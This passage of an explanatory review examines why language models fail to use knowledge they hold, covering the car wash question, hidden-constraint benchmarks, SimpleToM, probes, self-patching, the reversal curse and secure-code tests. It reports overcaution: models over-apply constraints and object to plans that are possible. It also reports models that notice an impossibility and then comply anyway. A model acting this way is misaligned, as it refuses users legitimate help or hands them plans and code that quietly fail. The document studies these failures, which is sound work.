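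Let *p*ₐ be the probability that a model chooses the action the constraint requires, here driving, when the constraint is active. Let *p*ᵣ be the probability that it chooses the same action after the constraint has been removed. Li and colleagues define selectivity as

*S* = *p*ₐ − *p*ᵣ

Selectivity is 1 for a model that always responds correctly to the constraint and 0 for a model that ignores it, even if the latter gets every ordinary car wash question right because its output is always "drive".

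Balanced accuracy puts *S* on a more familiar scale. It is the average of the shares of right answers on the two versions, ½(*p*ₐ + 1 − *p*ᵣ), which equals (1 + *S*)/2.

On a set of 100 such pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 had *p*ₐ = 1.00 and *p*ᵣ = 0.18. Its selectivity was therefore 0.82 and its balanced accuracy 0.91. It would have scored perfectly on a test containing only the active versions, but it over-applied constraints in 18% of its answers to the other versions, an error that Li and colleagues call over-activation.

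The difference between the ordinary score and the balanced one is always half of [*p*ᵣ − (1 − *p*ₐ)]. The ordinary score is therefore higher when a model over-applies constraints more often than it misses them. For Opus 4.6, the difference is half of 0.18, or 0.09.

### Distance against the need for a car

With an open model, researchers can read off the probability it gives to each answer, which reveals more than the answer alone. Li and colleagues did this with seven open models, using the score

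*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

which is positive when the model prefers walking. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to get coffee.

For coffee, it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. For the car wash, the distance shouldn't change the answer, so a model that applied the constraint would score below zero at every distance. Instead, six of the seven models preferred walking at short distances and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

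Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, scored +8.4 for coffee 10 metres away and +4.9 for a car wash at the same distance. It took some account of the car, but still rated walking to the car wash over a hundred times as probable as driving. It switched to driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. In effect, the need to bring the car acted like extra distance and did not rule out walking on short trips.

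The exception was gpt-oss-120B, whose scores favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. But its scores favoured walking only weakly even when the coffee was 10 metres away (+0.9). The constraint lowered its scores by 2.5 on average, slightly less than the 2.9 for Qwen3-32B, but enough to make the answer right.

Li and colleagues report that the car wash and coffee curves have similar shapes. The correlation was at least 0.80 for every model, including when they replaced the car wash with a petrol station or a tyre shop. This is weaker evidence than the switch from walking to driving, because any two curves that fall with distance will tend to correlate. A falling curve can also be reasonable if a model is slightly unsure what the person means. That might justify gpt-oss-120B's curve, but not the curves of the models that preferred walking.

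The result for gpt-oss-120B also depended on the method. Li and colleagues measured its preference before it generated any text. When Wunderlich asked it for an answer with reasoning, its answer was "drive" in only one of ten runs.

### Which hidden constraints models miss

To find out whether the problem went beyond cars, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts about work, shopping, travel and other everyday matters, and tested 14 models. The hidden constraints were of five kinds:

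- presence: an object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash
- capability: the proposed means can't do the job, like carrying a sofa on foot
- validity: something necessary is missing, such as a sound tyre on a car someone plans to drive
- scope: the place doesn't offer the service, like a petrol station that doesn't repair tyres
- procedure: a step or time window is missed, as when a shop is closed

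Presence constraints were the hardest for 12 of the 14 models. Average accuracy was 61.5% when a presence constraint was active, compared with 81.7% to 93.3% for the other kinds. Individual models ranged from 29.4% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models also did better when the misleading detail was less striking, for example when a car wash was two miles away instead of 50 metres. In 19 scenarios with three versions each, average accuracy rose from 70.0% with the most striking detail to 84.3% with the least.

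The 500 prompts included versions without the constraint, and most models did worse on those. But these versions often differed from the originals in other ways too, and of the 100 that Li and colleagues checked, only 4 were close enough to the originals for a fair comparison. So they built 100 stricter pairs. In one pair, the only change is that a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can carry. Ten models answered each version seven times.

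| Model | *p*ₐ | *p*ᵣ | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

All ten models over-applied constraints more often than they missed them, so ordinary scoring would have overstated the performance of every model. It would also have ranked them differently. For example, Opus 4.6 had the highest *p*ₐ but came fourth in selectivity.

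Models over-applied all five kinds of constraint about equally often, but most of the constraints they missed were about presence. On average, models chose the right action in 73% of answers when a presence constraint was active, and in at least 92% for each of the other kinds. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed no presence constraints, while GPT-5.4 missed more than half. Models chose driving only 46% of the time on average when the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

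Only DeepSeek V4 Pro had a higher selectivity than the human raters, but the human figure is inflated. Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of five raters agreed on the right action for each version. This rule alone guarantees the raters a selectivity of at least 0.6. The models had no such advantage, because their answers did not affect which pairs were kept. The raters were also trained and paid, and some had seen earlier drafts of the scenarios. Other people would probably do worse on the same pairs, perhaps much worse if they answered as quickly as Rapidata's participants.

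### What to add to the question

Jo tested which part of a prompt could correct the car wash answer by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times in each of six conditions, with the distance changed to 100 metres. The model was never right when it got the question alone or when the prompt told it to act as an expert adviser. It was right 6 of the 20 times when the prompt added facts about the user, including that she was at home and her Honda was parked in the driveway.

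The STAR template, which contains no facts about the car, did much better. With it, the model describes the situation, task, action and result, in that order. With this template and the adviser role, the model gave 17 right answers out of 20. Jo attributes this to the model having to write down the task before it could recommend anything. In all 17 right answers, the task it described centred on the car, such as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong answers the task centred on the person.

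The template was much less reliable inside a longer prompt. A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested it on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right 100 times out of 100 with the short prompt. When the same template was part of the 60-line prompt for InterviewMate, a product that coaches people during job interviews, the model was right 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 times out of 20 with another.

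Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may have led the model to answer before it had reasoned. In a separate trial, a reply began with "Short answer: Walk.", then went through the template, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. This fits Jo's explanation, but the long prompt also cast the model as a job candidate and limited answer length. Jo didn't move the template or remove the other instructions one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them hurt performance.

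Whether such additions count as cues depends on what they point to. The table lists some of them roughly from weakest to strongest. The tests used different models and questions, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable.

| Added words | What they point to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The couch has a light grey cover | Nothing relevant | Almost none |
| Think step by step | No particular fact | Almost none in Li and colleagues' test |
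| State the task before recommending an action | The goal | Jo: from 0% to 85% right |
| The car is parked at home | The fact needed | Jo: from 0% to 30% right |
| The couch is too heavy to carry | The constraint itself | Up to 16 points more right answers than with the grey cover |
| How will the car get washed if I walk? | The mistake in the answer | Jo: at least 95% corrected after failures without the template |

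A model that succeeds with the template has had a weak cue, because the instruction to state the task suggests that the goal matters, but it still has to work out that the car must make the trip. Telling a model where the car was gave it a stronger cue but helped less. A model may not use a fact it is given, just as the students who remembered the general's story often failed to connect it with the doctor's problem.

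Li and colleagues checked whether general instructions made models more selective or just more cautious. They tested three instructions on each of four models: to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the twelve combinations produced a reliable improvement: breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04.

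Instructing GPT-5.4 to list conditions made it slightly less selective, because it over-applied constraints more often and hardly ever noticed more of them. On the earlier set of 500 prompts, the same instruction had seemed to raise the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%. The two tests differ in several ways, so Li and colleagues don't claim to know why the results disagree.

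Another instruction, to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, had a much larger side effect. DeepSeek R1's success on active constraints barely changed, but its over-application rose by 31 percentage points and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Jo's template has not been tested for this side effect, and a model using it might also over-apply constraints, for example by insisting on driving to buy a gift card.

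### Salience bias

In July 2026, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* by Wu, Xue and colleagues gave a broader account of these errors. The researchers attribute them to salience bias, in which conspicuous details, especially numbers, lead a model to start calculating before it has checked whether the plan can work. For example, "50 metres" can lead a model to compare walking and driving times without considering that the car has to be there.

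One benchmark has 1,145 requests that no plan could satisfy, with numbers that make them look like ordinary planning problems. Examples include refuelling an electric car at a petrol station, carrying water in a slotted spoon, paying with a photograph of banknotes, and buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. To pass, a model must point out the impossibility and not produce a plan that ignores it. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed in 54.8% of cases, and eight models passed in fewer than 30%. Models did worse when a request contained more irrelevant numbers.

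These rates don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote requests that a strong model handled too easily and selected those that exposed failures. The test is also harder than choosing between two answers, because nobody asks the model whether the plan is possible. In that respect it is closer to level 4, like the flawed argument in the budget memo. This difference may help explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on Li and colleagues' pairs, passed only 14.4% of the time here.

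Many models mentioned the problem and then complied anyway. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of all cases. Wu and colleagues say that it complied 86.2% of the time after recognizing the trap, but that figure excludes cases in which it recognized the trap and properly refused. With those included, it complied in roughly six out of ten cases where it noticed something wrong. For Opus 4.7, the share was at most one in five. Because the model noticed the constraint in these cases, its failure is closer to a lack of inclination to act on it.

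Wu and colleagues returned to such cases and asked four models about the underlying fact without the misleading request. More than 90% of the answers were now correct. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but the wording of the task suppresses it. That is plausible, but they chose cases in which the model had already shown that it recognized the problem, so the result is weak evidence about the many cases in which a model never mentioned it.

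They also tried adding an instruction to check whether the task was feasible. This raised the pass rate considerably for both models they tested, more than requiring an explicit feasibility verdict before the answer. They suggest that a model can treat a required verdict as a formality and ignore it in the rest of its answer. But every request in the benchmark is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would always pass. Without matching requests that are possible, it is hard to know how much of the improvement comes from better judgment and how much from a greater readiness to object.

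### Is it only a trick question?

The car wash question is odd because people don't normally ask whether to walk or drive unless both would work. A cooperative listener might therefore assume that the car is already at the car wash, or that the person only wants to look at the prices. On this view, the models are replying sensibly to a misleading question.

A blog post, *The Car Wash Test*, replies that the question needs only the ordinary assumptions of conversation: the person is with their car, the car works, and they want to wash it at the place they mention. This reading is better because the owner could not drive the car to the car wash if it were already there. Also, the answers that recommended walking gave reasons such as fuel and exercise, and seldom an unusual interpretation of the question.

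Models also fail on other questions, which matters because a single question would be a poor basis for judging AI. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 brainteasers of 20 kinds, including one about whether to walk or drive to the lot to return a rental car. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, got 80.3% right, and GPT-4o got 39.7%. Most models did 2 to 8 points worse in Chinese, so quirks of English wording don't explain the errors. But *BrainBench* has no versions of the questions with the constraint removed, so some of the right answers could come from caution or a habit of looking for tricks.

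Li and colleagues' results suggest that the objection is partly right. By mid-2026, most models rarely missed hidden constraints of the other four kinds, at least when they had two answers to choose from. The car wash question tests the kind they missed most often, so it makes them look worse at using unstated facts than they generally are. Over-application is a wider problem that the question can't detect.

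### How newer models do

An undated poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, collected one answer each from 49 models, many of them released after Wunderlich's test. Thirty-six answered "walk", including GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The last two had each been right ten times out of ten in February. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 pro answered "drive", explaining that the car had to be at the car wash. Three of the 13 models that answered "drive" did not give that reason, including GPT-5.4 pro, whose answer was that walking 50 metres would be too tiring.

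The newest models with published answers to the car wash question all got it right. In Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5 each answered that the person should drive because the car had to be at the car wash. But each model answered only once, and no published result seems to cover the models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released since.

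By then the question was famous. Claude Fable 5 called it a "classic trick question", a description it may have learned from the many discussions online. In a separate debate among six models, also headed *I want to wash my car*, Perplexity's Sonar Pro gave the right answer and cited reports that most AI models fail the test. A model that recognizes the question can answer it correctly without inferring that the car must be at the car wash. Asking the same models whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card would be more informative, because the familiar answer, to drive, would then be wrong.

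## Whether unused knowledge is missing or only not called up

A model that recommends walking to the car wash may be unable to get from what it knows about washing cars to the right advice, or it may be able to only when the prompt brings up the relevant fact. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) calls the first explanation capacity limitation and the second latent competence. A reminder may be enough for a model with latent competence, while a model that lacks the capacity needs more training or a different design.

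### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky drew a similar distinction in 1965. He used "competence" for a speaker's knowledge of a language and "performance" for how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. A tired speaker may finish a long sentence ungrammatically, but linguists don't conclude that she has forgotten the grammar. Cognitive scientists apply the distinction to other abilities too. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) defines competence as the internal knowledge underlying a capacity and performance as the observable behaviour of a system exercising it.

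Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Machines sometimes fail in ways that people don't, and Firestone wants to know when such failures reflect a deep difference in ability and when they are superficial. He argues for "species-fair" comparisons. The grammar test on which models had to reply with only 1 or 2 may not have been species-fair.

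Whether failing to think of a fact is superficial depends on the ability being tested. If researchers want to know whether a model can work out what a misinformed person will do, they can fairly tell it that the person is misinformed. But if they want to know how well it predicts what people will do in ordinary life, noticing what people don't know is part of the task. A model that never notices this without help lacks some of the ability being tested.

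### What Mary knows and what she will do

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or know, and to use this to make sense of what they do. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested the two parts separately with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the till. Each story comes with three questions:

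- Mental state: is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- Behaviour: will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
- Judgment: Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The stories don't use words like "sees" and "thinks", so a model has to infer from everyday knowledge that nobody can see into a closed can. The mental state question is directly about Mary's knowledge. The other two questions depend on her knowledge but don't mention it, which puts them at level 3.

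A later version of the paper covers 21 models, of which GPT-5 is the newest. Guessing would give 50% on each question.

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |

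GPT-5 almost always recognized that Mary didn't know about the mould, but more than a third of the time it chose the action of someone who knew. It also did worse than o1-preview, an older OpenAI model, on both behaviour and judgment, so the gap had not shrunk with every release.

A model that gets nine out of ten yes-or-no judgment questions wrong must be following some rule rather than guessing, most likely judging Mary by what the reader knows. Some models may have taken "reasonable" to mean that buying mouldy crisps is a bad idea, whoever does it. This could explain part of the judgment gap but not the behaviour gap. People also answered the three questions more consistently than the models did.

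SimpleToM, like the car wash question, has the weakness that its right answers never vary. The main character is unaware of the problem in every story, so a model could get full marks for judgment by calling every action reasonable. The models clearly did not do this at the start, but a change in the prompt might lead them to. Stories in which Mary can see the mould, for example through a clear bag, would show whether a model was responding to what she knows.

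Performance also varied with the setting. Models predicted behaviour almost as well as mental states when the stories were about healthcare products. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models more alert when a story involves health or drugs.

### What a reminder did

Gu and colleagues next put each model's own answer to the mental state question into the prompt before asking about behaviour or judgment. They compared this reminder with an instruction to think step by step.

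| Model and question | No help | Reminder | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | 67.0% | 96.9% | 77.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgment | 24.9% | 84.1% | 39.4% |
| GPT-4o, behaviour | 49.5% | 82.8% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o, judgment | 15.3% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, behaviour | 58.2% | 89.5% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, judgment | 10.0% | 25.8% | 35.2% |

The behaviour results are good evidence that the model had the ability but didn't use it. The reminder only repeated what the model had already produced and suggested that this might be relevant. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rate on the behaviour questions fell from 33% to 3.1%, so it could nearly always predict Mary's next action from her ignorance.

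The reminder improved the other two models' judgments much less. Even with "Mary doesn't know" in its context, Llama 3.1 405B got about three-quarters of the judgment questions wrong. Either it couldn't infer from what Mary knew whether she had acted reasonably, or it was using a different standard of reasonableness.

A vaguer hint hardly helped. A standing instruction to consider the mental state of everyone involved changed the models' judgment scores by about 2 points at most, and their behaviour scores by between −2 and +6. People given the story of the general did well after an equally vague hint. The models seem to have needed someone to ask the specific question about Mary, which they could answer easily.

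Thinking step by step often failed because the steps left out the character's point of view. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o had to choose whether the neighbour would offer to help or keep a safe distance and alert animal control. Its steps mentioned the snake, that the neighbour saw Emily, and what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, but not how the neighbour could know. It chose animal control.

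More thinking of the same kind doesn't fix this. When Gu and colleagues increased o1's reasoning effort, its behaviour score rose only from 58.8% to 60.2% and its judgment score from 32.5% to 33.3%.

### Examples and brief retraining

In October 2026, Saxena and colleagues compared reminders with other kinds of help. They define the gap as

Δ = acc(explicit) − acc(applied)

where acc(explicit) is the share of right answers to questions about mental states, and acc(applied) is the share on questions that require using them. They report both shares as well, because a gap near zero could mean that a model is good at both or bad at both.

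On SimpleToM, Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.4% on mental states and 27.5% on behaviour and judgment together, a gap of 71.9 points. The researchers tried three kinds of help:

- a reminder about what the character knows
- a worked example, which was a question and its answer from a similar story
- brief retraining, in which the model took three small training steps on the same example before answering, and then returned to its original state

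Llama's behaviour score was 28.9% without help. It rose to 63.2% with the reminder, 66.0% with the example, 37.1% with retraining, and 69.7% with the reminder and retraining combined. So the model could do much better than it did without help, and most of the improvement needed no change to the model.

But the example that raised Llama's behaviour score also lowered its judgment score, from 26.2% to 14.0%. An example from a similar story raised the judgment score of gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, from 3.1% to 26.8%, and examples from different kinds of story raised it to 42.2%. A model can learn from an example how to reason about what people know, or just which answer tends to be right. The right answer to SimpleToM's judgment questions is always the same, so we can't use these scores to distinguish the two effects.

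Saxena and colleagues warn that an improvement shows that the original score understated what a model could achieve, but not that the model already had all the knowledge it needed. They checked this by retraining models on the text of the example stories without the answers. On a benchmark of nested beliefs, such as what Alice thinks Bob thinks, this didn't improve Llama's score at all, while retraining with the answers raised it by 13 points. Some of the "recovered" ability may therefore have come from the answers.

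They also warn against the opposite inference, that a model must lack a capacity if it still fails with every kind of help. The hardest of their four benchmarks, DynToM, follows characters whose mental states change from scene to scene. Even with tables of those mental states in the prompt, Qwen2.5 7B scored 42.2%, Llama 22.0% and gpt-oss-20B 14.5%. Each question had seven or eight options, so gpt-oss-20B scored close to chance. Supplying the facts was clearly not enough, which is evidence for a capacity limit. But worked examples raised Llama's score on questions about changes in mental states from 15.9% to 26.8%, so some other form of help might do better still.

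All three models are small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so their results may not carry over to the largest models. Scores can also depend on how researchers collect the answers. Gu and colleagues found that the same Llama model got 54.6% of judgment questions right, about twice its score in the later study. One possible reason is that Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the available answers instead of having it write one.

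### Looking for knowledge inside a model

Researchers can also look for unused knowledge directly. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. A probe is a simple program that learns to predict something from those numbers, such as whether a patient is in danger. If the probe is right when the model's answer was wrong, the model may have had the knowledge and not used it.

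Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this with 400 patient descriptions. Doctors had classified 144 as hazardous, for example because of a dangerous drug interaction, and 256 as benign. The researchers asked Qwen2.5 7B whether each case called for action. It correctly flagged 65 of the 144 hazardous cases, or 45.1%.

A probe of the model's internal activity separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. This means that, given one hazardous and one benign case chosen at random, the probe would rate the hazardous one as more dangerous 98.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

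Basu and colleagues subtract 45.1 from 98.2 and report a "knowledge-action gap" of 53 percentage points. But the 98.2 measures how well the probe ranks pairs of cases, while the 45.1 is the share of hazards the model's answers caught, which ignores false alarms. It is fairer to compare how many of the 400 cases each got right. The probe classified about 96% correctly and the model's answers about 70%, a gap of 26 points.

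Some of the remaining misses come from the scoring. A program counted a hazard as caught only if the answer contained certain phrases, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor", so it did not count answers that recommended contacting the patient's healthcare provider. With a better list of phrases, the share of hazards counted as caught rose from 45.1% to 72.9%. The hazards also included 21 privacy problems, for which calling a doctor is not the obvious advice.

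The probe's task may also have been easier than it seems, because a doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real patient messages. A probe that could do nothing but distinguish a doctor's writing from a patient's would have an AUROC of about 83%. Training and testing the probe only on the doctor's cases would remove this clue.

### Does a successful probe mean that the model knows?

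A probe can succeed because the information it needs is in the text, whether or not the model has understood it. Similarly, the description of a patient contains what a doctor needs to spot the danger even if nobody has read it. In Basu and colleagues' study, the probe's AUROC was already 96% at the earliest layer, where the model has done little processing of the text. The later layers added only about 2 points, so most of the probe's success is weak evidence of what the model worked out.

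The probe also learned from cases that doctors had labelled, while the model got only a short instruction. Some of the knowledge of what counts as a hazard may therefore have been in the probe. The evidence that the model had this knowledge would be stronger if a probe of a late layer of the model did much better than a similar program that had only the text.

Another test is to change the model's internal activity and see whether its answer changes. If the answer depends on what the probe has found, strengthening that signal should make the model catch more hazards. Basu and colleagues tried several ways of doing this. The most successful used the average difference in activity between the hazards the model caught and those it missed, and pushed the activity toward the pattern for caught hazards. A strong push corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had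 caught.

Another method identified 3,695 features of the model's internal activity that were associated with hazards. Setting the 20 most relevant features to their typical levels for hazards the model had caught changed none of its hazard decisions. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The features may instead have been associated with hazards without affecting the model's decisions.

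So a probe's success shows that information is available, but not that the model can use it. Chen and colleagues imagine a similar case, a person whose brain encodes the law of gravitation but who often misapplies it. Whether the model counts as knowing that a patient is in danger depends on whether knowing something requires using it as well as representing it correctly.

### Moving a fact to where the model can use it

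*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a model's internal activity can contain knowledge it fails to use. The researchers taught new facts to six small models by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on additional material. The models learned that the gene IGFBP3 is active in embryos and, separately, that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The researchers then asked which drug targets the gene that is active in embryos, a question the models had never seen.

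Before the training, the models could answer at most 6% of the questions about single facts. Afterwards, they answered at least 97% of them, but only 5% to 18% of the combined questions. Dai and colleagues call this difference the Knowing–Using Gap. It persisted in larger models and when the researchers taught more facts.

They looked for the cause with a method called self-patching:

1. Give the model a combined question and record its internal activity at the word for the starting point, here "embryo", in every layer.
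2. Ask the same question again, but replace the activity at that word in one layer with the recording from another layer.
3. Let the model finish, and check whether the answer is now right.
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

The recording comes from the model's own attempt at the same question, so it adds no new information. If moving it produces the right answer, the model had useful information in one layer that wasn't reaching the layer where it was needed.

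The table shows how three sizes of Qwen2.5 did on combined biomedical questions. For comparison, the researchers also had the models write out two steps of reasoning, and separately inserted activity recorded from an unrelated question.

| Model | No help | Written reasoning | Unrelated activity | Self-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
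| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

Activity from early or late layers helped when the researchers moved it into the middle ones. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models stored the new facts where they could be recalled directly, while the middle layers did the reasoning. The order of events during training fits this conclusion. In runs where a model eventually learned to answer a combined question, moving activity between layers often produced the right answer as soon as the model had memorized the facts, several rounds of training before it could answer without help. In other runs, progress stopped. Once a model can recite the facts, its training error is close to zero, which leaves little error to drive further learning.

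However, the self-patching scores are a best case. A question counts as solved if any pair of layers gives the right answer, and Qwen2.5 3B's 36 layers make 1,296 pairs. Someone has to know the answer already to see which pair worked. The test with unrelated activity always used the same layer for the recording and the replacement, so it had at most 36 chances per question, which may partly explain its lower score.

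A second experiment by Dai and colleagues avoids this problem. They changed the training so that activity in a middle layer became more like activity in a later one. They used the same pair of layers for every question and didn't interfere with the model afterwards. Accuracy on combined questions rose from 9.6% to 18.7% for Qwen2.5 3B and from 13.2% to 15.7% for Llama 3.2 3B. The gains support the idea that poor routing causes some of the errors, but both models still got more than four out of five questions wrong.

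Written reasoning got Qwen2.5 7B most of the way to its best-case score. Once a model has written the gene's name, it can finish the task with an answer it has memorized. The experiment also used isolated facts that the models had just learned. A concept like sunk cost appears in many contexts in a model's original training, so a failure to use such a concept may have a different cause.

### The reversal curse

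The reversal curse is the best-known case of knowledge that a model could state but not use. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often couldn't answer questions that started from B. A model might correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but be unable to name the famous band that played its first gig there. Many researchers concluded that models store such facts in only one direction.

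*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on 13 models with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model could answer questions about it in both directions and in different wordings.

By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. When they had to answer immediately, they still failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. GPT-5 answered 82.9% of questions about stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse.

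With multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the models. If they had stored the facts in only one direction, they should have had trouble with these questions too. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had stored the connection in both directions but couldn't always retrieve it. Multiple-choice questions are a weaker test, though, because a model may rule out wrong options or pick the name that seems most related to the question.

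Reasoning before answering reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from 9 points to 2. In general, it let reasoning models recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall immediately, compared with at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. This suggests that reasoning mostly helped the models recall stored facts rather than guess missing ones.

The curse is therefore much weaker in recent models than its name implies, at least for facts from Wikipedia. These facts may also appear in the opposite order in a model's training data, which would hide some of the original problem. A fact that appears only once in the training data, in one direction, is a harder test.

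Reasoning helped much more here than it did with Emily's snake. A question about the Boardwalk club specifies what to look for, so reasoning longer gives the model more chances to find the answer. The question about Emily's neighbour doesn't mention what he knows, so a model can reason for a long time without considering it.

### Habits of checking one's own thoughts

Models might lack the habit of asking themselves such questions. *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, an essay on an AI safety forum, argues that this lack explains much of why models seem so intelligent in some situations and so incompetent in others. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as pausing to consider what to work on next, looking for the best argument against a conclusion one likes, or double-checking an important step. According to the essay,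 much of the skill is remembering to do these things at the right moment.

People may overlook these habits because they have become automatic. The habits would also be hard to learn from text, since writers usually present their conclusions and reasons but seldom record each time they wondered whether they had made a mistake.

The essay's main evidence is a 2025 study by Kargupta and colleagues, who compared written reasoning from 18 models with recordings of people thinking aloud about the same problems. People spent more time thinking about how to approach a problem, while models often repeated checks. The models were capable of the more useful kinds of thinking but often failed to use them unprompted. The essay also cites research in which probes of a model's internal activity could predict whether its answer was correct. The model may have had signs of its errors that it didn't act on,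 though such probes are open to the same doubts as the probe for patients.

A related forum post, *Insofar As I Think LLMs "Don't Really Understand Things"*, compares a model's knowledge to a bag of photographs of small parts of a map. A person would try to assemble them into one map and notice if they didn't fit together. A model can connect three or four pieces to answer a question, but it leaves the rest in the bag. The post's main example is that models writing proofs sometimes give a symbol one meaning and later use it with another.

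Several readers replied that people do this too. One had played a video game for dozens of hours before noticing that two of their rules of thumb contradicted each other. The same reader remembered someone who recommended building a certain thing as soon as possible in another game, then put it near the bottom of a list of priorities. These are only anecdotes, but so are most of the post's examples. They suggest that both people and models can check whether their ideas fit together, but differ in how often they do.

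If models lack these habits, both hypotheses are partly right. A model may know that Mary can't see the mould and be able to predict what an uninformed shopper will do, as the reminder showed, but lack the separate skill of asking what Mary knows. Training could teach that skill. The essay cites a study in which modest practice at criticizing solutions greatly improved models' results on hard math problems.

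Prompts are less reliable. Kargupta and colleagues also told models to use the kind of thinking that had worked best on similar problems. This helped some models considerably, but it made results worse almost as often, especially for weaker models. Checking takes effort and can lead a model away from a right answer, so a useful habit of checking must include judging when a check is worthwhile.

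## Rules that models know but do not follow in code, medicine and business decisions

Someone who asks for a login page seldom mentions password theft, and a manager who wants a memo polished doesn't ask for a check on its economics. Such requests are at level 4, where whoever does the work must notice that a rule applies while working on something else. The best evidence on how often models notice comes from programming, because researchers can attack a finished program and see whether the attack works.

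### Secure code when nobody mentions security

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something it shouldn't. For example, a program that unpacks uploaded archives may handle ordinary archives correctly but let a specially made one write files outside the intended folder. The person who asked for the program is unlikely to discover the flaw by using it.

Models are good at answering questions about the rules for avoiding security flaws in code. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, turned published rules into 6,382 questions about what each rule requires, why breaking it is dangerous, and when and how to apply it. The four models they tested averaged between 86% and 97% on each set of rules. The models did worst at explaining why breaking a low-level rule causes harm.

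Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested whether six newer models follow such rules unprompted. They removed the code that had contained each of 150 real vulnerabilities, sometimes a single function and sometimes a large part of the project. A coding agent then had to write the missing code from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether the original attack still succeeded. The models produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best on security, but its code was both working and secure in only 25.1% of tasks.

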